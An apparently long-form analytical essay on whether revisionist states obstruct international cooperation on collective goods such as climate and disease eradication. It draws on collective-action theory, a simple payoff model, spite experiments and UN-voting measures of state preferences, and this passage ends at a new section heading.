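# Revisionist states and the obstruction of international cooperation on shared problems

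## Revisionist states, collective goods and the claim that links them

The international order of a period consists of the rules, institutions and distribution of influence through which states deal with one another. A revisionist state wants to change that order substantially, by whatever means. A status quo state is broadly content with the order and wants to keep it. For about a century, diplomats and scholars have worried about revisionist states mainly as a cause of war. A more recent worry is that a revisionist state will not help solve shared problems such as climate change, epidemics and, lately, the safety of artificial intelligence if the solution would support the existing order, even when the problem hurts its own people.

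The claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easily confused. In the strong form, a revisionist state will leave a shared problem unsolved, or block a solution, if the failure weakens the international order. In the weak form, the revisionist motive makes cooperation slower and more difficult, because negotiations take longer, each side wants more proof that the other is complying, and some agreements are no longer worth the effort. The weak form is compatible with every state wanting the problem solved, so more money, patience and inspection can overcome the obstacles it describes, but they will not persuade a government that prefers failure.

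### Collective goods and free-riding

A stable climate is a collective good, so all states benefit once somebody provides it, whether or not they contributed. States undersupply such goods even when none of them objects to the international order. An argument about revisionist motives has to start from this fact, because ordinary self-interest already predicts that cooperation will often fail.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group bears the full cost of its contribution but receives only its own share of the benefit, so it will contribute unprompted only if that share is worth more than the cost. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and brings $100 billion of benefit, spread evenly over fifty states. Each state would gain $2 billion, so none will pay the $10 billion alone, although together they would come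 out $90 billion ahead. Each does best by free-riding, which means wanting a collective good to be provided but leaving others to pay for it.

Olson expected small groups to provide collective goods better than large ones, which would need either coercion or a side benefit reserved for contributors. He also noticed an exception. If one state in the example stood to receive $20 billion of the benefit, it would pay the whole bill and still profit, and the other forty-nine would benefit without paying. This matters for rising powers because, as long as a dominant state finds it worthwhile to keep trade routes open or rescue failing banks, a rising state has every reason to let it.

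A free rider does not contribute to a collective good but would be worse off without it. Obstruction means acting to stop or weaken others' provision of the good, and the strong form of the claim requires a state that gains more from the good's absence than it loses. Outside observers can find it hard to tell free riding from obstruction, because a refusal to contribute is consistent with both.

### What one unwilling state can ruin

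How much damage an unwilling state can do depends on how states' separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the main possibilities in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied them to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Here x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the efforts of n states, and G is the amount of the good that everyone receives.

For emissions cuts, the collective good is the sum of each state's contribution, G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a state that refuses to cut subtracts only its own share. That loss is small for a small state and large for China, which emits roughly 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, but even without China the other states' cuts still do some good. A big emitter can also do more harm than withholding its own share. It can raise its emissions and so cancel what others achieve,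 and its refusal can persuade competitors that they would be foolish to go first.

For disease eradication, by contrast, G is the minimum of the efforts. The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 only because every country with the virus had stopped its transmission. One remaining reservoir would have been enough to reinfect the rest. Any state with an outbreak, however poor or weak, can therefore prevent eradication by doing nothing. But the other states then have a strong interest in paying for its vaccinations. A government that merely lacks the money will usually accept, while one that wants the campaign to fail will refuse, so refusing free help is stronger evidence of an intent to obstruct than failing to act. Governments also refuse, however, because they are suspicious of foreigners or do not control the territory.

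In asteroid defence, G is the maximum of the efforts, because one successful deflection protects everybody. NASA tested the method in 2022, when it steered its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour. A state that stays out of such a project does it no harm. To obstruct it, the state would have to sabotage the mission or threaten to treat the launch as an attack, and it could hardly do either unnoticed.

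These differences limit where a popular remedy can work. Al Majalla's *The Center Cannot Hold* recommends that Washington seek cooperation with China on pandemics and climate change but keep a backup plan in which allies and partners would supply a much greater share of global public goods if cooperation failed. The backup plan is feasible for emissions, though expensive, and it also works where one capable supplier is enough, as may be the case for a new vaccine. It does not work for detecting an outbreak early in a country whose government conceals it, because allied spending cannot replace the missing report.

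Negotiating rules can also give a single state more power to block cooperation than the problem itself would. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so the least willing state can block an agreement even on emissions, just as it can block an eradication campaign. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, blames reliance on consensus among large numbers of governments for delay and deadlock, citing the failed Doha round of world trade talks and the long negotiation of a pandemic treaty. Large numbers and a demanding rule can produce that result even when no revisionist state takes part.

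### From Versailles to power transition theory

The word "revisionist" had a narrow meaning at first. Between the world wars, The Conversation recounts, it described the countries that opposed the Treaty of Versailles, the settlement imposed on Germany in 1919. The British historian E. H. Carr argued more generally in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that satisfied powers preach peace and a harmony of interests because the existing arrangements suit them, and that simply defending those arrangements must sooner or later end in war. He wanted methods of peaceful change. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), contrasted the policy of the status quo with what he called imperialism, any attempt to overturn the existing relations of power. Both writers were thinking of territory, armies and prestige.

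A. F. K. Organski turned the distinction into a theory of major war in *World Politics* (1958). In his power transition theory, a dominant state leads an order that benefits itself and its friends. Industrial growth then makes other states more powerful, and the danger of war is greatest when a challenger that is dissatisfied with the order catches up with the dominant state. A challenger that is content with the order may overtake the dominant state peacefully.

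Later work in this tradition added collective goods. *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power* (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019) summarises the common view that leading states write the rules, allocate status and supply goods such as security and trading systems, and that they hold the order together partly by providing or withdrawing those goods. The linking claim depends on this last point. If a leading state owes part of its authority to the goods it supplies, then a rival that wants to reduce that authority has a reason to dislike the supply, or at least the supplier.

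This reason may be weak, however, and whether it applies at all depends on what the rival objects to. The American political scientist Randall Schweller, whose work has shaped much of the later discussion, placed states on a single scale according to how much they would sacrifice to change or defend the status quo. Cooley and colleagues object that such a scale "tells us nothing about what a revisionist state is dissatisfied with". This objection is serious for cooperation on shared problems, because a government that wants a disputed province, or more warships than its neighbour, need not care who eradicates polio.

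Schweller also distinguishes revisionists with limited aims from those with unlimited aims. States with limited aims want a border moved, a larger vote in an institution or recognition as an equal, and reasonable concessions can satisfy them without wrecking the international order. States with unlimited aims reject the order itself. The Strategist's *Can "revisionists" rule the world?* (2019) adds that such powers will run risks and use force to get their way, and says it is hard to tell which kind Russia and China are. The strong form of the claim fits states with unlimited aims much better, because a state with limited aims has more to gain by trading its cooperation for concessions than by making cooperation impossible.

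### Supporters, shirkers and spoilers

In *After Unipolarity*, a 2011 article on Chinese visions of world order, Schweller and Pu proposed that the future order would depend on whether emerging powers act as supporters, spoilers or shirkers. A supporter does its share of the work of running the existing order. A shirker, as The Strategist defines it, refuses its fair share of the burden, and a spoiler undercuts the order. When the issue is a collective good, shirkers free-ride and spoilers obstruct. The Strategist also observes that China has shown all three behaviours over time, which suggests that the terms describe conduct on a given issue better than a country.

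Theories of power transition cast the rising state as a spoiler, which Schweller finds odd because a rising power is by definition doing better out of the present order than anyone else. To overthrow that order, it would have to risk its gains in an enormously costly war, then pay to set up and run an untested replacement. He draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, which holds that people tend to avoid gambles when they are ahead and accept them when they are losing. A state that gains steadily can also afford to wait for recognition, but it becomes impatient when it senses that its growth is about to stop. On this reasoning, China would be satisfied while it is rising and demanding if it stalled.

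Schweller also gives more practical reasons. Most rising powers lack the full range of means for a global challenge, and rapid growth causes so much upheaval at home that their governments have little attention to spare. Prestige also brings obligations, so a state may prefer not to seek a leading position. His example is the United States, which declined to take over leadership from a weakening Britain until the attack on Pearl Harbor forced it to.

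Most of this is deduction, and it establishes less than it seems to. The argument about prestige explains why a rising power would not be a spoiler, but it implies that such a power would shirk rather than support cooperation. The argument about gains applies only to states that are gaining. The Strategist counts Russia as a declining power, and if people gamble when they are losing, we should expect to find spoilers among declining powers.

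Schweller's own work on nationalism suggests the opposite, even for China. Schweller (2014), in *China's Aspirations and the Clash of Nationalisms in East Asia*, expects Chinese foreign policy to become more assertive whether the country's rise continues or stalls. The same paper contains the nearest thing to a mechanism for the strong form of the claim. He argues that before any military contest, a challenger must delegitimise the dominant state's authority, which other states accept partly because they find the existing order useful. One could infer that a challenger gains when the order visibly fails to deliver, but this also assumes that onlookers will blame the dominant state rather than the state that caused the failure.

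The idea requires a lot of interpretation, as one example in that paper shows. Schweller lists China's refusal to accept legally binding emission cuts at the Copenhagen climate conference among the acts of 2009 and 2010 that implied a Chinese challenge to the post-Cold War order in East Asia, "regardless of Beijing's intentions". The same list includes the harassment of an American surveillance ship and protests over arms sales to Taiwan. But China had a fast-growing economy that ran on coal, so it had a plain reason to refuse binding cuts whatever it thought of American leadership, and Olson's free rider would have refused them too.

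### Who makes the claim

Policy writers mostly state the claim in something close to its weak form. A partial exception is CNAS (2013), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It listed the lack of a meaningful climate deal, a trade round stuck for a decade and incoherent responses to North Korea and Iran. It reported as "the standard view" that a contest between emerging and established powers over the future of the global system was blocking progress. The list was fair at the time, but failures during a period of rivalry do not show that rivalry caused them, and the states concerned adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change two years later.

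The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), published that December during Donald Trump's first term, brought the phrase "revisionist powers" to a wide public. It named China and Russia as revisionist powers that were trying to change the international order in their favour, and distinguished them from the "rogue states" of Iran and North Korea. It also accused repressive leaders of working together to "corrupt multilateral organizations". That charge concerns the use of institutions, which is different from saying that China or Russia would rather leave a common problem unsolved. On the same page as the label, the White House wrote that the intentions of both countries were "not necessarily fixed" and that the United States stood ready to cooperate with them where interests coincided.

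The strategy also shows why not every act of resistance should be read as revisionism. Its chapter on prosperity calls American leadership "indispensable to countering an anti-growth energy agenda" that would harm the country's economy and energy security. This commits the United States to opposing a certain kind of climate policy, and the stated motive is cost. A government can set out to weaken other states' provision of a collective good for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with the international order.

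A year later The Japan Times (2018) printed a clear statement of the weak form, arguing that competition between the United States and its allies and "revisionist authoritarian regimes such as China and Russia" was worsening the prospects for dealing with migration, economic crises and climate change. On this account, instability among the great powers spreads to everything else. Jones, in a paper on major-power rivalry published by the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that negotiators on global issues should assume distrust and back every commitment with independent verification. Neither argument requires a revisionist state, since two states that like the existing rules but fear each other would face the same delays and inspection costs.

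Scholars who studied what emerging powers wanted from institutions have tended to find shirkers or reformers rather than the spoilers the claim predicts. Stuenkel (2010), replying to the American foreign-policy scholar Stewart Patrick in *Emerging powers are more responsible than Patrick suggests*, conceded that these states should contribute more to global public goods but held that they accept the order's underlying values. Kahler reached a similar verdict in a study of Brazil, China and India that predates his 2026 paper. Based on their conduct in economic negotiations and security regimes, he judged them moderate reformers who wanted more influence inside existing forums and more freedom to set their own policies. Both studies predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and neither was about Russia.

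Even the premise that revisionist states drive the rivalry is open to challenge. Ashford (2021) tested the assumption stated in her title, *Revisionist states are the cause of great-power competition*, and found "remarkably limited evidence" for it. By 2026 Kahler took a darker view of the great powers than his earlier study had taken of the emerging ones, and he no longer limited it to the challengers. He describes nationalist programmes in China, Russia and the United States, whose leaders see multilateral institutions as constraints on national power and keep their distance from them. Such a government may withdraw from a common effort because it dislikes being bound, yet still hope that the effort succeeds.

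## How the motive changes what a state wants from others

Whether a government wants a common effort to succeed without it depends on how much it gains from the result and how much it objects to strengthening the existing order. A simple model can measure both on one scale, using invented numbers only to show where a state's attitude reverses.

Let K be the number of states that contribute to a collective good. Each contribution costs its maker c and gives every state b, the contributor included. It also strengthens the existing order by s, since success reflects well on the institutions and leading states that organised it. A revisionist state dislikes this with weight r, while for a status quo state r is zero. A state's payoff is then

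bK − cx − rsK

where x is 1 if the state contributes and 0 if it does not.

With four states, b = 3 and c = 5, a status quo state receives 12 and gives up 5 if all four contribute, a net gain of 7. If it stayed out while the other three contributed, it would gain 9. Contributing leaves it 2 worse off because its own contribution returns only 3 of the 5 it gives up. This state is Olson's free rider, and it gains 3 from every contribution by another state.

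If one of the four is a revisionist with rs = 2, another state's contribution brings it a benefit of 3 and a political loss of 2, so it is 1 better off. At rs = 4, the same contribution leaves it 1 worse off, and it would accept a loss of up to 3 to stop the other three states from contributing.

| Dislike of the boost to the order (rs) | Value to the state of another's contribution | Net result of contributing itself | Payment that would win its contribution |
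|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −2 | more than 2 |
| 2 | +1 | −4 | more than 4 |
| 4 | −1 | −6 | more than 6 |

The state refuses to contribute in every row, but free riders and obstructers respond differently when others go ahead. A free rider is pleased, while an obstructer will accept some loss to make the others stop.

The dividing line between them is rs = b, so disliking the order is not enough to make a state obstruct. The state in the middle row is revisionist but would still rather see the problem solved, so the strong form of the claim does not hold for it.

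### What a hostile reaction proves

Only the product of r and s matters in the model, so the same government can obstruct one project and free-ride on another. An American-led vaccine programme might raise American standing considerably, while an exchange of weather data barely changes any country's standing. A government with the same r in both cases could obstruct the programme but willingly use the data.

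A hostile reaction may also have a commercial motive, as with the American energy policy of 2017. An oil exporter loses sales when other states cut their emissions. If the lost sales outweigh what it gains from a stable climate, its b is negative. With b = −1 and r = 0, another state's contribution is worth −1 to it, the same as to the revisionist in the bottom row, so both will obstruct.

To tell a revisionist from the oil exporter, one would have to change s and leave the good unchanged, for example by having a different organisation run the same programme or by giving the credit to a state that the objector likes. A revisionist should then object less, because the programme no longer strengthens the order it dislikes. The oil exporter should object as much as before, because leaving a tonne of oil in the ground costs it the same whoever runs the programme. Real negotiations seldom allow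 such a clean comparison, since a change of host usually comes with a change of terms.

What a government gives up to oppose a programme also helps show how strongly it objects. It loses almost nothing by speaking against somebody else's programme, and may do so to please an ally or its own voters. If it gives up money, trade or goodwill to stop the programme, it objects at least strongly enough to accept that loss.

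### Payments, threats and deadlock

If the other states' conduct is fixed, any payment above 2 wins the free rider's contribution. The obstructer needs more than 6, because it also wants compensation for the boost to the order. On these numbers, the other three states could afford to pay either one, since each contribution brings them 3 apiece, or 9 together. But they may hesitate to pay that much to an obstructer that wants to overturn the order they live in.

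A common way to deal with free riders is to make each state's contribution depend on the others', but this threat doesn't work on an obstructer. If the other three states credibly refuse to contribute unless the fourth does, a free rider gets 7 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins without any payment. An obstructer gets −9 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it prefers to let the whole effort collapse.

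The revisionist with rs = 2 also rejects this bargain. It would gain 4 from a good provided by all four states, after subtracting the political loss, but would lose 5 by contributing. It would be glad to see the other three go ahead, but it prefers no agreement to one that includes it. The American political scientist Kenneth Oye called a situation like this "deadlock" in a 1985 essay on cooperation under anarchy, the absence of an authority above states to enforce their promises. In a deadlock, no deal exists that both sides prefer to having no deal. Oye advised anyone puzzled by a failure to cooperate to check first whether the parties had any common interest.

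His advice matters because inspection and the other usual remedies are designed for cases where there is a deal to protect. In the model, a revisionist is in deadlock over the four-state agreement once rs exceeds 1.75, well below the value of 3 at which it starts to obstruct.

Side payments can make cooperation possible in some of these cases. Each contribution gives the four states 12 between them, costs 5 and harms the revisionist by rs, which leaves a joint surplus of 7 − rs. If rs is below 7, the winners can compensate the revisionist and still gain. If rs is above 7, the revisionist loses more than everyone else gains, and the others would not willingly pay enough to get its consent.

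### Caring about relative gains

Hostility to the order is easy to confuse with a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from a deal compared with its rival. In a simple model, a state with this concern values a deal at its own gain minus k times its rival's gain, where k is the weight it puts on the rival's gain.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 5 as before, but there are only two states. If the rival alone contributes, the state gains 3 and the rival loses 2, so the contribution is worth 3 + 2k to the state. The more competitive the state is, the more it values its rival taking a net loss to provide something that benefits them both. The obstructer with rs = 4 would lose 1 from the same contribution, so it would try to prevent it.

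A state concerned with relative gains dislikes a lopsided bargain. If both states contribute, each gains 1. But if the rival has better technology and can do its part for 3 instead of 5, the deal is worth 1 to the state and 3 to the rival. On the competitive scale that is 1 − 3k, so the state refuses once k exceeds 1/3. The solution is to change the split, for instance by having the rival share its technology. A fairer split of the costs would not remove the obstructer's main objection.

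American political scientists long disputed how much such concerns matter. In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others argued that self-interested states could cooperate under anarchy if they dealt with each other repeatedly and had institutions to expose cheats. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that this account misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He argued that a state must fear even a partner that keeps its word, because the partner may turn its larger gain into power and use that power later. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a study guide to Grieco's argument, gives his formula as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain and W the partner's. Here k multiplies the gap between the two gains instead of the partner's whole gain, so the deal worth 1 and 3 would fail at k above 1/2 instead of 1/3.

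The repeated game that textbooks use to illustrate the case for cooperation cannot refute Grieco. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that this minimal game compares the long-run value of cooperation with that of conflict, and gives liberals no grounds to dismiss a concern for relative gains. One has to add that concern to the game and see how much cooperation survives.

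Duncan Snidal found in 1991 that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two states, but matter much less when the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma (one in which each side does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does), and less still when there are more than two competitors. Suppose four states each compare themselves with the average of the other three, and two of them make the deal worth 1 and 3. The state that gains 1 sees an average gain of 1 among the others, because two of them gain nothing. It refuses the deal only if k, the weight it puts on others' gains, is above 1. With only two states, the limit was 1/3. A state that stays out of such deals also falls behind those that make them.

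Snidal's result depends on the state comparing its gains with those of every other state. If it worries about one rival and ignores the rest, concern over relative gains hinders cooperation as much as it would between two states, however many governments take part. The result is therefore more reassuring about trade among twenty mid-sized economies than about anything that the United States and China each regard as a contest with the other.

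Earlier writers had mostly traced the dispute to different assumptions about what states want. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) instead derives k, the concern for relative gains, from the constraints states face, using a game in which they care only about their own gains. If the losses from fighting would be small enough to make war a real option, a state must worry that its partner will use a larger gain to conquer it, so it acts as if it objected to the gain itself. If the losses would be too large for war to be worthwhile, the worry fades and the same state accepts the same deal.

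Powell's argument is a reason for caution about r as well. A government may oppose a stronger order because it expects that order to be used against it, through sanctions or pressure to change its political system. Credible protection against those uses would lower that government's r, but not the r of a government that wants the order gone as an end in itself.

### Spite in the laboratory

Economists have tested with real money whether people give up a gain to keep others from gaining more. *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) describes one such experiment with students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Students played in groups of seven and were not allowed to talk. In each of ten rounds, every student had 10 units to keep or invest, and each unit invested paid a fixed return to all seven. They then played ten more rounds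 with a different return.

In half of the session the return was 0.7, so a student who invested a unit got back less than a unit, as in the ordinary free-rider problem. In the other half the return was 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and a student earned most by investing everything, whatever the others did.

Even then, a student who wants to come first has a reason to hold back. If the other six invest all their units, a student who does the same earns 100, like everyone else. A student who invests nothing earns about 96 but reduces the other six students' earnings to about 86 each. Investing everything therefore earns a student the most money, but keeping everything puts that student ahead of the others. Saijo and Nakamura called this the spite dilemma. If people compare their earnings with the average of the other players, a relative-gains weight of just 0.3 is enough to make them hold back.

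Many of the students held back to some degree. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) reprinted the data from the sessions in which students had a detailed table of payoffs. With the high return, they invested an average of 7.5 units out of 10 when the low return came first and 5.8 when the high return came first, so they gave up the profit on 2.5 to 4.2 units a round. With the low return, where a money-maximiser would invest nothing, they invested about 2. The students strayed further from their own interest when cooperating was the profitable choice than when free-riding was, and Saijo and Nakamura attributed this surprising result to spite.

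The gap between 7.5 and 5.8 suggests that confusion about an unfamiliar game also explains part of it. Confusion should shrink with practice, whereas a settled wish to beat one's classmates should not depend much on which game comes first. Saijo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment in Shanghai in 2006 with 56 undergraduates, who invested 9.0 units at the high return when that game came second and 7.4 when it came first.

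The Shanghai students invested more than the Japanese in every condition. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half of them showed they had noticed that they could get ahead by holding back, and said they had wanted the money. Saijo and colleagues concluded that the Japanese students were more spiteful, though the two sets of sessions were fifteen years apart. They also report that a Canadian team repeated the original design in 2001 and found no spite.

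The strongest challenge came from a study Saijo co-wrote, *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2000), which ran the same experiment in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. Participants were in groups of four and had nine tokens each, which they decided how to divide at ten different rates of return in every round. At two of these rates, investing everything paid best, but participants held back 13.3 per cent of their tokens in the United States, 11.3 per cent in Japan, 5.9 per cent in the Netherlands and 2.8 per cent in Spain. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

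Brandts and colleagues also ran sessions in which a mistake cost participants the same amount whether they wrongly kept a token or wrongly invested one. Participants kept about 9 per cent of their tokens when investing earned them more, and invested 36 per cent when keeping earned them more. Careless errors alone would have produced similar figures in both cases, so some of the 36 per cent must reflect real willingness to cooperate. The 9 per cent may reflect a little spite or only error.

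Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, used a more direct method. He used separate games to measure how spiteful, fair-minded or selfish each subject was, then checked which trait predicted that person's contributions. Spite was the weakest predictor, both where contributing cost money and where it paid. A dislike of inequality and a wish to avoid blame were much better predictors. Saijo (2006), in *The Experimental Method*, defended the finding in a review of a decade of experiments, describing spite as a trait his group had found among Japanese subjects.

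Spite can even support cooperation. *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato) describes two-person experiments in which subjects could announce in advance that they would contribute nothing. Fewer and fewer did so as the rounds went on, because the other player would punish them by contributing less, even though this lowered the punisher's own payoff. A free rider who expects that reaction has a reason to take part.

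### From students to states

A player trying to come first in the spite dilemma wants others to invest, because each unit someone else invests raises the player's own earnings more than the investor's. These experiments therefore capture a concern for relative gains but not obstruction as the model defines it, since no player loses when others contribute.

Games in which people can destroy each other's earnings come closer. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies with about 24,000 participants and found that people destroyed someone else's money in about 30 per cent of cases, though they could make no money by it. In the games that offer the plainest choice to destroy, they did so less often when it cost them something. Being watched also held them back. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, describe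 an experiment in which players destroyed a victim's money in nearly 40 per cent of decisions when it might also have disappeared by chance, against 8.5 per cent when the victim could be sure who was responsible. If governments behave similarly, we should expect untraceable sabotage to be more common than open votes against a popular programme.

Much of the destruction seems to come from fear. In one game that Jeon and Mago review, a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings, which made retaliation impossible. Nobody did this when only one player had the power, but when both had it, the rate of destruction reached 77.8 per cent. Other experiments found unprovoked destruction at rates of 11 to 15 per cent, so fear does not explain all of it.

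Laboratory experiments can show that some people will pay to make others worse off, and that this varies with price, secrecy and fear. They cannot show how large r is for any government. No contribution in these games strengthened an international order, and the stakes were about ten dollars. A foreign ministry, unlike a student, also has superiors, lobbies and months to think. Jeon and Mago report that, in a project with more than 10,000 participants, destruction rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided in groups where no one could be singled out. It fell again when group members had to justify themselves to one another, and a cabinet could resemble either kind of group.

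The national comparisons in the 2007 paper are its least useful part for judging states. The Japanese students were more spiteful and the Chinese students more cooperative, yet Western strategists call China revisionist and treat Japan as a main supporter of the existing order. Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998) offers a better starting point for thinking about governments. In its model, each player puts a weight on the opponent's income, and the weight depends partly on how generous or spiteful the player believes the opponent to be. Two states that expect spite from each other could therefore both behave like obstructers, even if neither started out as one.

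### When failure hurts enough

A sufficiently dangerous problem should stop a revisionist state from obstructing cooperation, however much it dislikes the order, but over a wide range of danger it still won't contribute unprompted. Suppose the political loss, rs, stays at 4 while b rises from 3 as the problem becomes more dangerous. Once b passes 4, other states' contributions are worth having, and the obstructer becomes a free rider. Above 5.25, it prefers an enforced agreement among all four states to no agreement. It contributes unprompted only when b exceeds 9, the cost of contributing plus the political loss.

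Here b is the benefit as the government sees it. Rulers who can shelter themselves from an epidemic, or who expect a warmer climate to hurt their rivals more, may judge it to be far smaller than the benefit to their people. The political loss may also grow with the danger, because whoever averts a worse danger gets more credit, so s may rise along with b. If both double, b becomes 6 and rs becomes 8, and the revisionist has more reason to obstruct than before. Sharing the credit with the revisionist would keep s down, but a leading state that owes part of its authority to such successes may not want to share it.

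## How revisionist states are identified, and why the label is disputed

In the model, a revisionist state's conduct depends on how much it dislikes the international order, but Gallop and Minhas write in *A network approach to measuring state preferences* that it is impossible to observe what states want. They note that scholars usually infer it from votes at the United Nations or from alliances. The most tempting inference is circular, because if an observer calls a state revisionist for blocking an agreement, the label cannot then explain why the state blocked it. Schweller came close to this by listing China's refusal of binding emission cuts at Copenhagen as a sign of a challenge to the order. The reasoning becomes circular if someone then gives that challenge as the reason for the refusal.

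The political scientists DiCicco and Sanchez, whose scheme Zhang summarises, distinguish revisionist preferences (dissatisfaction with the status quo) from a revisionist strategy and from a revisionist tendency or role. Obstruction is part of a strategy, so the claim that revisionism leads states to obstruct cooperation holds only if a revisionist preference existed before the obstruction and caused it. A state can be dissatisfied for decades without doing much about it.

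An independent measure must therefore use conduct other than the refusal to cooperate, preferably earlier conduct. It should identify which part of the international order the state dislikes, since a shared problem may involve only one part. Researchers also have to apply the measure to states that nobody suspects of revisionism. In *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, Chan, Hu and He (2019) complain that writers who call China revisionist and the United States a status quo power rarely compare the two countries' conduct systematically. Without that comparison, a long list of Chinese violations may show only that great powers break rules.

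### Joining, complying and changing the rules

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made the best-known early attempt to measure whether a state is revisionist in *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003). Three of his indicators are whether a state joins the main international institutions, whether it complies with their rules, and whether it tries to change those rules in ways that defeat their original purpose. Two more are whether its leaders want a radical redistribution of power and whether they act to bring one about. China had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Johnston found that some of its behaviour was closer to that of a status quo power than sceptics believed.

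Joining is the weakest of these signs. The National Interest's *The False Promise of Chinese Integration into the Liberal International Order* describes the order as a collection of forums from which states pick what suits them, and notes that even Syria and North Korea take an active part in several. Compliance is better evidence, especially when it requires sacrifice, but it misses a state that seeks large changes by permitted means. In Stanford APARC's *Problems with Revisionism*, Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, argues that China wants different outcomes from international institutions but does not reject their processes. She reserves the word "revolutionary" for states that want different outcomes and also reject the processes. A law-abiding state can still be revisionist if revisionism means wanting substantial change by whatever means.

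The indicator about changing the rules comes closest to the definition, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) uses the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to illustrate the distinction. A shift in voting shares would not be substantial, because the IMF's lending would stay the same. The change would be substantial if China took over the leadership and began to lend without conditions, because the IMF would then work on a different principle. By that standard, the paper describes China so far as a defender of many existing institutions that has also tried, with partial success, to create new ones.

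Johnston later dropped the idea of a single order. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), he looked separately at domains such as trade, human rights, the environment and military affairs, and found that China supports some of these orders, opposes others and partly supports the rest. Averaging across them would hide differences that matter for cooperation. A government that resists the human rights order may not object to the trade order, so its record on human rights is poor evidence of what it will do in a trade negotiation.

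### Positions estimated from votes

General Assembly votes are useful because almost every state votes on the same questions. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) used votes from 1946 to 2012 to estimate each country's ideal point, its position on a single line, for each year. They interpret this position as the country's attitude to the liberal order led by the United States.

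In outline, the model gives each country a reluctance score for each resolution,

Z = βθ + ε

where θ is the country's ideal point that year, β measures how sharply the resolution divides countries along the line, and ε stands for everything else that affected the vote. If Z falls below a first threshold the country votes yes, above a second threshold it votes no, and in between it abstains. Suppose β is 1, the thresholds are 0 and 1, and higher values of θ lie nearer the American end. A country at −1 will then most likely vote yes, a country at 0.5 will most likely abstain, and one at 2 will most likely vote no. Researchers see only the votes, so they have a computer search for the positions and thresholds that fit all of them best.

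Comparing years is harder because the agenda changes. A country that abstained last year and votes no this year may have changed its position, or it may be facing a harsher text. But the Assembly votes repeatedly on many resolutions with the same wording. For these, the model can hold β and the thresholds fixed and treat a different vote as a change in the country's position.

This feature matters for a dispute about 2025. According to FlowingData's *Map of countries aligning with China* (2026), the Guardian used an analysis by the polling firm Focaldata to map countries whose voting had shifted towards China's between 2024 and 2025. Focaldata measured how closely each country's votes correlated with those of China and the United States, and found the world's centre of gravity closer to Beijing than at any other time this century. But Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the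 U.S* used ideal points and found that most countries stayed roughly where they were, while the American position moved so far that it was hard to place with the model. Israel and Argentina followed the United States most closely, and a few other countries shifted the same way.

Both findings can come from the same votes. If a country votes yes on the same ten resolutions in both years, while the United States votes yes on four of them in the first year and one in the second, the country's agreement with the United States drops from 40 to 10 per cent even though its own votes have not changed. Unlike a measure of similarity, ideal points can show which of two countries moved, so Good Authority has the better account of the cause.

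The size of the shift in United States voting does not establish that the country became revisionist to the same degree. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), relaying a Japanese report, says that the Trump administration opposed 90 per cent of the resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed by a vote that year. This figure excludes the many resolutions that pass without a vote. IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, warns that voting data give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority and too little to areas of consensus.

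A deeper problem is that the Assembly's majority is not the same as the international order. In December 1974 the Assembly voted 120 to 6 to adopt a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. The majority wanted to rewrite the rules of the world economy, and the United States and the five other states that voted no were defending the existing rules. A voting scale with the United States near one end also does not clearly show when the United States turns against the order it built, because the order's most loyal defender and a government that scorns the United Nations could both vote no on nearly everything. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) examines whether such votes need a second dimension.

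The content of a vote can be more informative than a state's voting score. On 24 February 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing a UN General Assembly resolution on the war in Ukraine, after refusing to blame Russia for the invasion (Fortune, 2025). China abstained. The ban on conquest is a central rule of the post-1945 order, so the vote bears directly on the American attitude to that order, though the United States may also have wanted to keep Moscow at the negotiating table.

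### Comparing the United States with China

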